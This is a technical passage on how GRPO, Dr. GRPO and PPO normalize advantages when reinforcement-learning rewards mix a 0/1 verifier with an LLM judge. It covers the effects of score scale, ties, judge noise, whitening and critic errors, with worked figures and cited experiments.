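To measure such errors, Zheng and colleagues wrote 55 variants of each of 60 travel plans, changing the wording, order or formatting but not the content. A consistent judge would give every variant of a plan the same score. Three language models graded the variants, as well as the unchanged plans five times. For medium- and high-quality plans serving eight people, the variance was 1.10 across variants and 0.42 across exact repeats. Scores run from 1 to 10, so the error from presentation has a standard deviation of about one point, or 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Running the judge twice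 is a poor test for this error. For example, Gemini-3-Flash gave identical scores on every repeat, but its variance across variants was as high as 1.72.

An error of 0.12 is more than twice the spread of group J. A judge with independent errors of that size would rarely give eight scores as close together as 0.70 to 0.84, so the narrow range is some evidence that the judge's errors are smaller. The errors may also be similar for all eight answers, because responses from one policy tend to share a style. If the judge overrates that style, it raises every score in the group, and GRPO removes this shared error when it subtracts the mean. Zheng and colleagues deliberately varied the presentation, so their figure probably overstates the error that remains within a real group.

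A fixed rubric reduced the inconsistency in some cases. It cut Gemini-3-Flash's variance across variants from 1.57 to 0.82 for plans serving eight people, but raised it from 0.45 to 0.70 for plans serving two. Lower variance is not enough to help under GRPO, because dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges whatever spread is left. If a rubric halves the judge's errors but also halves the gaps between good and bad answers, the advantages are as noisy as before. The judges' scores for poor plans also varied less across variants, clustering near the lowest marks, but in a group of eight poor plans GRPO would stretch those scores to the same spread as any other group's.

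Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, a study of language-model agents that work on tasks over several turns, derive a lower bound on the noise in a GRPO update. They too treat each reward as a true mean plus an error with variance $s^2$. If $\hat g$ is the estimated gradient for one prompt and $g$ its expected value, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat g - g \rVert^2 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{G}\cdot\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2,$$

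where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of all possible scores on that prompt. For a given error, halving the spread makes the lower bound four times as high. The bound can't grow without limit, because $\sigma^2$ includes $s^2$ and the ratio therefore never exceeds 1. It reaches 1 when the entire spread is error.

Dividing a group's scores by their spread scales the signal and the error equally, so it doesn't make that group less reliable. It does harm when the program adds the groups together, because GRPO gives a group with tiny, meaningless differences as much weight as a group with large, real ones. Without the division, the group with tiny differences would hardly affect the batch.

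If low-spread groups are mostly noise, discarding them should help, and it did in most of the GRPO runs by Wang and colleagues. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on only the highest-variance prompts at each step. This raised the model's best success rate from 12.1 to 21.1 percent on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and by 1.2 and 2.2 points on two mathematics tasks. On FrozenLake, a navigation game in which the prompts had similar variances, the rate fell from 70.9 to 67.9 percent.

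Their rewards came from the tasks themselves, so these results don't measure a judge's error. A large spread in rewards doesn't guarantee a useful signal either. When Wang and colleagues made the movements in FrozenLake 80 to 100 percent random, luck alone spread out the rewards, and the filter no longer helped.

### Coarse scales, ties and ε

This all assumes the judge's scale is fine enough to avoid ties. If the judge rounds to one decimal place, group J becomes three scores of 0.7 and five of 0.8. The advantages are −1.29 and +0.77, the same as when a verifier marks five of eight responses correct, and the mass is still 8. If the judge gives whole marks from 1 to 5, all eight responses get a 4 and every advantage is 0. Apart from the small effect of $\varepsilon$, coarser marks therefore either leave a group's mass at 8 or reduce it to 0.

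The formula for silent groups extends easily to more than two scores. If the judge gives mark $j$ with probability $p_j$ and grades the responses independently, all $G$ marks agree with probability

$$\sum_j p_j^{\,G}.$$

A judge that gives 70 percent of responses a 4 and splits the rest evenly between 3 and 5 produces a silent group of eight, in which all scores tie, about 6 percent of the time. If it gives 90 percent of responses a 4 and the rest a 5, 43 percent of groups are silent, the same as for a verifier on problems with a 10 percent pass rate. A verifier on such problems may therefore account for close to half of the mass when paired with a coarse judge, compared with 36 percent when paired with a judge that never ties.

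The recommendation data show how much ties matter. Before reinforcement learning, 55 percent of the comparisons between eight lists had no signal when only one person's titles counted, compared with 12 percent when everyone's did. Ties remained common for requests with a single reply, because few of the model's titles matched that reply. These requests made up 41 percent of ReMaRk's groups, but Li and colleagues measured their share of the squared advantages at the start of training at only 9.6 percent.

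A coarse scale protects against some judge errors. If all eight answers deserve something close to a 4, an error of a tenth of a mark disappears in the rounding. But if the answers lie close to the boundary between two marks, the same error can lift one answer from 4 to 5 while the others stay at 4, and that answer gets an advantage of +2.65. Coarse marks make magnified errors less frequent but not smaller, and they also hide real differences between answers that are as small as the errors they remove.

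GRPO adds the constant $\varepsilon$ to the spread before dividing, but at the value Li and colleagues use, 0.0001, it offers little protection with a judge that marks in hundredths. The smallest nonzero spread such a judge can produce is 0.0033, and a group with that spread keeps 94 percent of its mass. The constant matters for a reward model that returns many decimal places. If seven scores tie and the eighth is 0.0001 higher, the group keeps about 6 percent of its mass. The constant also removes differences that come only from rounding in the computer's arithmetic.

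A developer could choose a much larger $\varepsilon$, such as 0.05. Group V would then keep 83 percent of its mass and group J only 23 percent, so the judge's share of their combined mass would fall from 50 to 22 percent. But $\varepsilon$ is a fixed number of points on the grader's scale, so its effect depends on that scale. If the same judge marked out of 100, group J would have a spread of 4.6 and keep 98 percent of its mass.

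### When small differences deserve full weight

Small differences can also be reliable. A program that returns the share of tests passed gives 0.90 for 18 out of 20 and 0.95 for 19, every time. A judge may be consistent too, yet use only the range from 0.7 to 0.9. A gap of 0.05 from that judge may reflect as large a difference in quality as a gap of 0.25 from one that uses the whole scale, and dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the two comparable.

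Without division by $\sigma$, much of this information would hardly affect the model. Wang and colleagues prove that the length of a prompt's expected gradient is then at most $\sigma$ times the typical length of a response's log-probability gradient. This bound is about eleven times lower for a prompt with group J's spread than for one with group V's. Even if the ranking in group J is correct, larger contributions from other groups would outweigh what the model could learn from it. GRPO removes $\sigma$ from the bound, so a small but accurate difference can move the model as far as a large one.

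Li and colleagues have some evidence for this. When they drew all requests equally often, dividing by each group's spread instead of the batch's raised the test recall of the fractional score by 0.58 points (interval 0.19 to 0.98). That figure comes from a single pair of runs with a 2-billion-parameter model. The votes also have sampling error. If a fifth of all potential respondents would name a film, the fraction who name it in a sample of five has a standard error of 0.18.

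Even a reliably measured difference in reward may be unimportant. Wang and colleagues sorted Sokoban prompts by the spread of their rewards and did a separate training run on each quarter. The success rates were 21.1 and 19.5 percent for the two quarters with the largest spread and 10.7 and 11.0 percent for the other two. Solving a puzzle adds 10 points, so a group whose rewards lie within a few tenths of each other can't contain both solved and failed attempts. Rewards in such a group differ mainly because of the penalty of 0.1 per move. The game counts moves without error, but a model that learns to fail in fewer moves is no closer to solving the puzzle.

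A developer can at least check a judge's reliability by rewording a sample of responses without changing their content and scoring them again. If the judge's error in group J had a standard deviation of 0.01, real differences in quality would account for about 95 percent of the advantage mass. With a standard deviation of 0.04, they would account for less than a quarter.

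## What changes when the standard deviation is no longer divided out?

Dr. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score and leaves the result as it is:

$$A_i = r_i - \mu$$

Without the division by σ, the best answer in group J has an advantage of 0.07 instead of 1.53, and a correct answer in group V has 0.5 instead of 1. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced this version in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* because dividing by σ gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never solves, which they call a question-level difficulty bias. They derive the gradient of the expected score and find that it contains a baseline but not σ, so they conclude that σ doesn't belong in the update. They also remove GRPO's division of each response's loss by its length, which doesn't change the advantages.

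Subtracting the mean of the other responses instead, as the older method REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) does, only multiplies every advantage by a constant:

$$r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j = \frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_i - \mu)$$

Dr. GRPO scales the expected gradient by (G − 1)/G, where G is the number of responses sampled per prompt. Liu and colleagues note that the learning rate can absorb this factor, but that works only if all groups are the same size. Suppose a developer samples 16 responses to each verified prompt but only 4 to each judged prompt, because judging is expensive. The expected update is then 15/16 of the true gradient for verified prompts and 3/4 for judged ones, so the judged prompts lose a fifth of their weight relative to the verified ones. RLOO avoids this loss because its baseline excludes the response being scored.

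### Weight follows spread

Without the division, the advantage mass of a group is

$$\sum_i A_i^2 = \sum_i (r_i - \mu)^2 = G\sigma^2.$$

GRPO gives every group with unequal scores a mass of $G$, while Dr. GRPO gives it a mass proportional to the variance of its scores. For a 0/1 verifier, Bay and Yearick prove that the group's average contribution under GRPO is $\sigma(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-)$. Dr. GRPO does not divide by $\sigma$, so the contribution becomes $\sigma^2(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-)$.

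Group V has a spread of 0.5 and a mass of 2, while Group J has a spread of about 0.046 and a mass of 0.017. The typical advantage in a group (the root mean square) equals its spread, so the verifier's is about 11 times the judge's. Mass scales with the square of the advantage, so the verifier's mass is about 119 times the judge's, and the judge has less than 1 percent of the total.

These figures assume that the judge marks on a scale from 0 to 1. The same judge could express the same opinions out of 10 or out of 100:

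| Judge's scale | Spread of group J | Mass of group J | Mass of group V | Judge's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.046 | 0.017 | 2 | 0.8% |
| 0 to 10 | 0.46 | 1.68 | 2 | 46% |
| 0 to 100 | 4.6 | 168 | 2 | 98.8% |

Multiplying a judge's scores by $c$ multiplies its advantages by $c$ and its mass by $c^2$. Under GRPO, the judge would have half the mass in every row.

When judges and verifiers both score from 0 to 1, the largest possible standard deviation is 0.5, which a verifier reaches when it marks half of the responses correct. No judge can have more mass than that verifier, and most will have much less. Even a judge's group with a standard deviation of 0.2, more than four times that of group J, would have only 14 percent of the mass when paired with group V.

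The verifier's own mass depends on how hard its problems are. If the model solves a prompt with probability $p$, the expected mass of a group is $(G-1)\,p(1-p)$, with silent groups counted as zero. The table gives the verifier's share when half of the groups are its own and the other half have the spread of group J:

| Success probability | GRPO | No division, judge out of 1 | No division, judge out of 10 | No division, judge out of 100 |
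|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8% | 99% | 51% | 1.0% |
| 0.05 | 25.2% | 95% | 17% | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 7.2% | 80% | 4% | 0.04% |

When the judge scores out of 10, the verifier and judge have equal weight on medium problems, but the verifier's share falls faster than under GRPO as problems get harder. Hard problems produce more silent groups under either method, and without the division, their mixed groups also have less mass.

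A judge's errors increase the spread of its scores and therefore its weight. Suppose the judge in group J also makes independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.12. The variance rises from 0.0021 to about 0.0165, so the group has almost eight times as much mass, and 87 percent of that mass comes from error. This noisy group still has only 6 percent of the combined mass of groups J and V, compared with half under GRPO. But if the judge marks out of 10, the noisy group has 87 percent of the combined mass. Dropping the division therefore limits the damage from a judge's errors only when the judge's scoring unit is small.

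### An exchange rate between graders

The argument for Dr. GRPO is that its update follows the gradient of the expected score without bias. In a run with mixed graders, the expected score is a sum of success rates and judge scores, so the scales of the scores determine how much each grader counts. If the judge marks from 0 to 1, raising an answer from 0.70 to 0.84 counts as much as raising the chance of solving a mathematics problem by 14 percentage points. If it marks out of 100, the same improvement counts as much as solving 14 more problems. The update follows the objective in both cases, but the developer may have set the judge's weight in that objective only by asking for marks out of 100 in its prompt.

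Reward models make this harder to notice, because many have no fixed range. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* uses a Bradley–Terry reward model, trained on comparisons between answers. In the standard form, a gap of one point means the higher-scoring answer should win a comparison about 73 percent of the time. That point has no particular relation to the point a verifier gives for a correct answer. If a reward model's scores had a spread of 1 within a group of eight, the group would have a mass of 8, four times that of group V.

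Some developers put scores on a common scale before combining them. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) ask a language model for an overall mark from 0 to 10, then divide it by 10 so that its scale does not make it dominate the other scores, which run from 0 to 1. This equalizes the possible range of the scores, but a judge's scores still have a small spread if it uses only a narrow part of that range.

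A developer can also deliberately weight a judge by multiplying its scores, which works under Dr. GRPO but has no effect under GRPO. Multiplying group J's scores by 10.9 would give it the same mass as group V. A fixed multiplier doesn't keep the graders balanced, though, because the spread changes as the model learns. If a judge's spread halves, its mass falls to a quarter. Weng and colleagues expect responses to the same prompt to become closer in overall quality during training, so they gradually remove the overall mark from their reward.

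### Does dropping the division help?

Most published comparisons use one kind of grader throughout a run. They test whether dividing by the standard deviation helps the model learn from that grader, but not how it changes the relative weight of two graders used in the same batch.

With a 0/1 verifier, the effect seems to be small. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on competition mathematics. Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers than GRPO, but the runs differed in both the length correction and the division by σ, so we can't tell how much the division contributed. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, changed the two one at a time, training a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics problems. After 80 steps, two Dr. GRPO runs with different random seeds reached 52.9 and 54.4 percent accuracy, while the standard GRPO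 run reached 52.6 percent. The gaps between the methods are about as large as the differences between seeds.

Hou also flipped 10 percent of the verifier's verdicts at random in two GRPO runs, which achieved 91 and 106 percent of the accuracy gain from correct verdicts. The flips shrink the expected gradient of the success rate to 80 percent of its size. GRPO's division does not cancel this shrinkage in general, although Hou argues that it does so exactly. Flipped verdicts are still 0 or 1, so at a success rate of one half the standard deviation stays at 0.5 and the division leaves the shrinkage in place. A better explanation for the results is Adam, which largely removes a constant factor from the gradient when one grader scores everything. In a run that mixes a verifier and a judge, Adam could not restore the verifier's lost 20 percent relative to the judge, with or without the division.

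Reward-model scores gave a clearer result. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality* trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts, with eight responses per prompt and scores from the reward model Athene-RM-8B. Two of its three comparisons added a reward for responses that differ from the others in the group, measured either by wording or by meaning. GPT-4o judged the trained models on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 and the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard 2.0. The figures are win rates in percent:

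| Reward | AlpacaEval, with division | AlpacaEval, without | Arena-Hard, with division | Arena-Hard, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 48.7 | 52.6 | 61.1 | 68.1 |
| Quality and varied wording | 48.5 | 53.8 | 65.3 | 71.9 |
| Quality and varied meaning | 51.6 | 55.2 | 69.7 | 68.8 |

Five of the six comparisons favour leaving out the division. The Arena-Hard results are less certain than they look because the intervals around 61.1 and 68.1 overlap slightly. All three models also gave more varied answers without the division. The paper attributes the gains to noise in the reward model's scores, which the division magnifies. It reports little effect on mathematics with 0/1 scores, where the differences between scores are real.

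Weng and colleagues found the same direction with a different grader. Their score combined a rubric, an overall mark and programs that check explicit requirements such as length. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B once with GRPO's division and once with

$$A_i = 6\,(r_i - \mu).$$

The factor of 6 keeps the advantages at roughly their usual size. It equals $1/\sigma$ when the standard deviation is 1/6, so advantages are smaller than under GRPO in groups with a standard deviation below 1/6 and larger in groups above it. For example, scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 become −3, 0 and 3, while scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 become −0.3, 0 and 0.3. GRPO would turn both sets into about −1.22, 0 and 1.22.

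The two runs looked alike at first. Later, the run with the fixed factor improved faster and reached a higher peak, both in training score and on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Weng and colleagues present this as a diagnostic. The curves are smoothed and come from a single pair of runs, with a different judge from their main experiments. The result isn't universal. In one pair of film-recommendation runs by Li and colleagues, dividing by each group's spread instead of the batch's gave slightly higher recall.

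### When the size of a difference carries information

Forecasting provides stronger evidence, along with a reason that doesn't depend on errors by the grader. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, to search the news and give probabilities for future events. A formula scored each forecast once the outcome was known. One pair of runs used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and the outcome, and another used the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Within each pair, only the division by σ differed. After 39 training steps, the models made 3,188 forecasts on new questions:

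| Training score | Division by σ | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Invalid forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | no | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Log | yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log | no | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

Invalid forecasts receive the worst possible Brier score, 2, which inflates the gap in the Brier pair. Without them, the two averages would be about 0.714 and 0.672, a gap less than half as large. The log pair has few invalid forecasts, so its gap of 0.09 is better evidence. The untrained model had a Brier score of 0.731 on this test, so by that measure both runs with the division ended worse than they began. The runs did not differ significantly in how often the model's most likely outcome was correct. The damage was mainly to the probabilities, which had become too extreme.

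For example, suppose an event has an 80 percent chance of happening, and the model's forecasts for it cluster closely around 80 percent. Raising the forecast a little improves the Brier score if the event happens and worsens it if the event does not. Near 80 percent, the loss is four times as large as the gain, but the gain is four times as likely. The two therefore balance on average, and training does not push the forecast up or down overall.

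All forecasts in a group face the same outcome, so their scores are four times as spread out when the event fails to happen. GRPO divides by that spread and removes the factor of four. The gain now has the same size as the loss but is still four times as likely, so training pushes the forecasts upwards. Ye and colleagues show that, for large groups, the division changes the target probability of outcome $k$ from $q(k)$ to

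$$\tilde q(k) \propto \frac{q(k)}{\sigma_k + \varepsilon},$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the spread of the scores if $k$ happens. If $\varepsilon$ is negligible, the odds in the example change from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, a target of 94 percent. Once the forecasts have moved up, the imbalance grows and the target moves still closer to certainty. With more than two outcomes, the division can also flatten the probabilities or shift them between outcomes.

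This argument holds even when the grader makes no mistakes. The Brier score is exact, and an honest forecast is the best one because of the size of each difference between scores. A judge's scores rarely have such a precise meaning, but if a gap of 0.5 means a serious fault and a gap of 0.05 means a slightly awkward sentence, dividing by the standard deviation discards that information too.

### Verified and judged prompts in Olmo 3

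Ettinger and colleagues stopped dividing by the standard deviation when they trained the Olmo 3 reasoning models with both verifiers and a judge. Their judge scores from 0 to 1, the same range as a verifier, so they avoided the extreme case in which a judge scoring out of 100 far outweighs the verifiers in a batch.

But a shared range doesn't make the weights equal. The judge scores about a fifth of the prompts. If every judged group had the spread of group J and every other group looked like group V, the judge would have 0.2 percent of the mass. With a judge spread of 0.2, it would have about 4 percent. If the verified problems were also so hard that each group had only one correct response, the judge's share would still be below 9 percent. Under GRPO, it would be a fifth in all of these cases. The true figure depends on how widely the judge's scores varied within groups, but it is probably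 well below a fifth.

The filter for silent groups in Olmo 3's training doesn't reduce this imbalance, because group J passes it despite having less than 1 percent of group V's mass. As silent verifier groups are replaced, near-silent judge groups can take up a growing share of the batch while adding little to the update.

### The division as an adaptive step size

There is also a case for keeping the division, which treats $1/\sigma$ as a step size suited to each prompt. The safe length of a step depends on curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. Where the curvature is high, a long step can overshoot. For the expected score $J$ on one prompt, the matrix of second derivatives is

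$$\nabla^2 J = \mathbb{E}\left[(r-\mu)\,\frac{\nabla^2 \pi_\theta}{\pi_\theta}\right], \qquad \lVert \nabla^2 J \rVert \le \sigma \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left\lVert \frac{\nabla^2 \pi_\theta}{\pi_\theta} \right\rVert^2}.$$

The bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The square-root term in it depends on the policy and not on the scores, so a prompt whose scores vary little also has low curvature. Wang and colleagues' bound on the gradient shrinks with σ in the same way. A prompt with a small σ therefore has a small gradient but allows a large step, which dividing by σ provides.

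The derivation applies to judges as well as verifiers because it doesn't require scores to be 0 or 1. A step size proportional to $1/\sigma$ also compensates for the scoring scale. If a judge marks out of 100 instead of 1, the gradient and the curvature both become 100 times as large, and the step size becomes one hundredth as large.

The argument is weaker when several prompts share the same parameters. Using a different divisor for each prompt can reverse the direction of an update, while a step size changes only its length. Suppose that moving one parameter makes answers longer, and that each unit of movement raises a verifier's success rate by 0.05 and lowers a judge's average score by 0.01. These changes add up to 0.04, so Dr. GRPO makes answers longer. GRPO divides the verifier's change by about 0.5 and the judge's by about 0.046, which gives 0.10 and −0.22. These add up to −0.12, so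 GRPO makes answers shorter. The division makes the judge outweigh the verifier, but curvature doesn't determine which of them should have more weight.

Even on a single prompt, the argument needs the scores to be reliable. If $g$ is the true gradient, $V$ the variance of its estimate and $L$ the curvature, the step size that guarantees the most expected improvement is

$$\eta^* = \frac{1}{L}\cdot\frac{\lVert g \rVert^2}{\lVert g \rVert^2 + V}.$$

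If a grader makes no errors, $\lVert g \rVert^2$ and $V$ shrink together as the spread gets smaller, so the fraction stays the same and the best step size grows like $1/\sigma$, as it must for the defence to hold. If a judge makes errors, $V$ stays large as the real differences in quality disappear. The fraction then falls faster than $1/L$ grows, so the best step size approaches zero, but GRPO still divides by the spread of the errors and takes a full-sized step. The defence therefore holds for an accurate verifier, or for a program that returns the exact share of tests passed, but not for a judge whose small score differences are mostly error.

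## How does PPO with a learned critic treat the two scales?

PPO compares each response with the critic's prediction instead of a group mean, so one response per prompt is enough. The example PPO command from OpenRLHF, an open-source training library, samples exactly one. In the simplest case, if a response to prompt $x$ scores $r$ and the critic predicted $V(x)$, the advantage is

$$A = r - V(x).$$

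This formula doesn't divide by the spread, so the advantage keeps the scale of the scores, as in Dr. GRPO. However, the baseline is now a prediction, which can be wrong.

### From one score to many tokens

NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL* describes a critic with the same architecture as the policy, except that it outputs a single number. It makes a new prediction at every token, so its estimate can rise or fall as the response takes shape. The grader's score arrives only at the last token. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) passes it back to the earlier ones:

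$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda A_{t+1}.$$

Here $s_t$ is the text before token $t$, and $r_t$ is zero until the last token, where it equals the score. The discount factor $\gamma$ is typically 1 for language models. The other constant, $\lambda$, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far back the score reaches. Suppose a three-token response scores 1, and the critic's predictions before the three tokens are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8:

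| Token | Prediction | δ | Advantage, λ = 1 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With $\lambda = 1$, the later predictions cancel, and each token's advantage is the final score minus the prediction at that point. With $\lambda = 0$, the advantage is only the change in the prediction immediately after that token. Lower values of $\lambda$ reduce noise but make the advantage depend more on the critic. NVIDIA's example and Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* use 0.95, while OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide* gives 1 as the default.

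If all scores and predictions become ten times as large, all the advantages do too. GAE therefore does not narrow the gap between groups V and J.

The parameter $\lambda$ in advantage estimation can change the balance between verifiers and judges when they grade responses of different lengths. Suppose the critic predicts the same value $V$ at every token and the response then earns a reward $r$. With $\lambda = 1$, every token gets the full difference $r - V$, so the squared advantages in a 4,000-token solution add up to ten times as much as those in a 400-token chat answer. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the credit shrinks by 5 percent with each token back from the end, and both responses have a total of about $10(r-V)^2$. NVIDIA supports an option from VAPO, a version of PPO for long reasoning, that sets $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\alpha l)$ for a response of $l$ tokens. With $\alpha = 0.05$, this gives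 0.95 at 400 tokens and 0.995 at 4,000, so the longer response's total is again about ten times the shorter one's.

To separate scale from length, we assume from here on that $\lambda = 1$, that all responses are equally long and that the critic's prediction doesn't change during a response. Each episode then has a single advantage.

### One divisor for the whole batch

Many PPO programs whiten the advantages before the update, which means subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. In verl, a training library from ByteDance, the GAE function whitens over all the response tokens in the batch it receives. Its inputs include the scores, the critic's predictions and a mask marking the response tokens, but no label for the prompt, task or grader, so it can't whiten each grader's advantages separately.

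The OpenRLHF and NVIDIA guides describe a switch for the same step but don't specify which episodes it covers. The AReaL library lets users compute the mean and standard deviation over the batch or over each group, according to its guide, *PPO, GRPO, and Related Algorithms*. Hugging Face has a separate option, off by default, for whitening the rewards.

Suppose a batch has equal numbers of groups like V and J, and the critic correctly predicts 0.5 for one and 0.77 for the other. The advantages already average zero, and their standard deviation is

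$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5^2 + 0.0458^2}{2}} \approx 0.355.$$

Dividing by 0.355 gives typical advantages of 1.41 for the verifier and 0.13 for the judge. The ratio is still about 11 to 1, and the verifier still has more than 99 percent of the advantage mass. Other mixtures have other divisors:

| Batch | Divisor | Typical advantage, V | Typical advantage, J |
|---|---|---|---|
| J only | 0.046 | – | 1.00 |
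| Nine J groups for each V group | 0.164 | 3.05 | 0.28 |
| Equal numbers | 0.355 | 1.41 | 0.13 |
| Equal numbers, judge marks out of 100 | 3.26 | 0.15 | 1.41 |

In a run with only the judge, whitening brings the judge's typical advantage to 1, so the narrow range of its scores does no harm. Adding an equal number of verifier groups cuts the judge's typical advantage to 0.13, even though its scores are the same. The standard deviation of the whitened batch is 1 in every row, so a developer who monitors only that number won't see the drop.

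OpenRLHF complicates the last row further because it limits raw scores to the range from −10 to 10 by default. Unless rescaled first, a judge's marks of 70 to 84 would all become 10, and the policy couldn't learn from them which answer was better.

The scale also matters when PPO penalizes drift from the original model. In NVIDIA's description, the program subtracts this penalty from the reward at every token, so it can offset the grader's score. Suppose one response's log-probability has risen by 2 relative to the original model, while the others in its group have not changed. With Hugging Face's default coefficient of 0.05, that response loses 0.1 points. This is more than the best answer in group J gains over the average one (0.07), but only a fifth of what a correct answer gains in group V (0.5). Whitening doesn't change these proportions, because it divides the score and the penalty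 by the same number.

### What the critic's mistakes add

If the critic's prediction is too high by $e$, the advantage becomes

$$A_i = (r_i - \mu) - e,$$

and its mean square over the group is $\sigma^2 + e^2$. The same error is trivial next to a large spread and overwhelming next to a small one:

| Critic's error | Error's share of V's mass | Error's share of J's mass | J's share of the combined mass |
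|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.04% | 5% | 0.9% |
| 0.05 | 1% | 54% | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 4% | 83% | 4.4% |
| 0.2 | 14% | 95% | 13% |

If the critic's prediction is off by 0.1, a correct answer in group V gets an advantage of 0.4 or 0.6 instead of 0.5, and wrong answers still get a negative one. In group J, a prediction of 0.67 instead of 0.77 gives all eight answers positive advantages, from 0.03 to 0.17, so the update raises the probability of even the worst answer. The judge's share grows with the error (last column), but almost all of the added mass comes from the critic.

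With $\lambda = 1$, this error doesn't bias the update, because the critic's prediction depends only on text before the token. It does add noise, which is worst when there is only one sampled response per prompt, so gradients from different responses to the same prompt can't offset each other.

The mean of a group is also an imperfect estimate of the expected score, but its error is smaller when the scores are less spread out. For eight responses, the error is typically $\sigma/\sqrt{8}$, or about 0.18 for a prompt like V and 0.016 for one like J. A critic with an error of 0.1 is a more accurate baseline than the group mean for the verifier, but for the judge its error is about six times as large as the group mean's.

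The problem is larger with a lower $\lambda$, because the critic's later predictions then affect which tokens get credit. At $\lambda = 0$, if the critic's estimate wrongly rises by 0.1 after a certain phrase, that phrase gets an advantage of 0.1, which is larger than any real difference from the mean in group J. Such an error favours particular tokens, so it can bias the update as well as add noise.

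The critic's errors are likely to be largest at the start of training. Suppose an untrained critic predicts 0 for every prompt. The unwhitened advantages are then the raw scores, and the judge has 54 percent of the mass because its average score is high. Whitening first subtracts the batch mean, 0.635. Before division by the standard deviation, correct answers in group V would have an advantage of 0.365 and wrong ones −0.635, while answers in group J would have advantages between 0.065 and 0.205. Training would still make every answer in group J more probable, because subtracting one mean for the whole batch can't correct errors that differ between graders.

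Both NVIDIA and OpenRLHF let developers train only the critic for the first steps, while the policy stays fixed. This should remove the difference in average scores fairly quickly. Predicting which judged prompts will score 0.72 and which will score 0.82 is harder, and the critic's training only weakly pushes it to learn this.

### Why the critic learns more about the verifier

The critic learns by minimizing the squared difference between its prediction and the score. verl calculates the critic's targets before it whitens the advantages, so the targets keep the original scale. Large score differences therefore count for more in the critic's training too.

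Suppose success rates on verified prompts vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3, while average scores on judged prompts vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. A critic that predicts only each grader's overall average can reduce its mean squared error on verified prompts by 0.09 if it learns each prompt's success rate. Learning each judged prompt's average score reduces the error on those prompts by only 0.0025. The reduction on verified prompts is 36 times as large, so a critic with limited capacity or training time will probably learn the differences between verified prompts first.

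The usual diagnostic would hardly show that the critic had learned nothing about the judged prompts. NVIDIA logs the explained variance,

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R - V)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)},$$

where $R$ is the critic's target and higher values are better. Take equal numbers of episodes from the two graders, with the judge's scores centred on 0.77 and spread out within each prompt as in group J. A critic that predicts every prompt's average correctly has an explained variance of 0.44. One that does so for the verifier but predicts 0.77 for every judged prompt has 0.43. Calculated for the judge alone, the two values are 0.54 and 0, so developers need to log this figure separately for each grader.

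A judge with a large scale reverses the imbalance. In Hugging Face's sample log, a reward model scored two summaries 3.92 and 6.84. If the critic's prediction is off by 3 points on that scale, it adds nine times as much to the squared error as a prediction of 0 for a response that a verifier scores 1.

Large score scales can also slow the critic's learning when an implementation limits how far its predictions move per batch. Hugging Face's default and NVIDIA's example both clip the critic's loss at 0.2, so an episode stops updating a prediction that has moved more than 0.2 towards its target since sampling. This is a mild restriction for scores between 0 and 1. But if a judge marked out of 100 and its average score was 77, a critic starting at 0 and moving 0.2 per batch would need about 385 batches to reach that average. Until then, most of the magnitude of the judge's advantages would come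 from the critic's error.

### When every response fails

When every response in a group fails, their advantages are all zero under GRPO and Dr. GRPO, but usually not under PPO. If the critic predicted 0.05 and all eight responses score 0, each one gets an advantage of −0.05. The group's mass is then 0.02, slightly more than group J's 0.017.

These small penalties balance the large advantage of a rare success. If the prediction of 0.05 is right, one response in twenty gets +0.95 and the other nineteen get −0.05 each, which add up to zero. A group of eight failures makes those eight attempts less likely, but it contains no example of a better one. If the model cannot solve the problem, the critic should eventually predict 0, and every advantage in the group becomes zero.

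Whitening can make these advantages large. In a batch with equal numbers of judge groups like J and verifier groups with a 5 percent success rate, the divisor is about 0.157. A correct answer then gets an advantage of 6.0 and a wrong one −0.32, while the typical advantage in group J is 0.29. Each failed attempt therefore gets about as much weight as a typical judged answer. The verifier still has 96 percent of the mass, because most of its mass comes from the rare successes. This share is about the same as with mean-only advantages.

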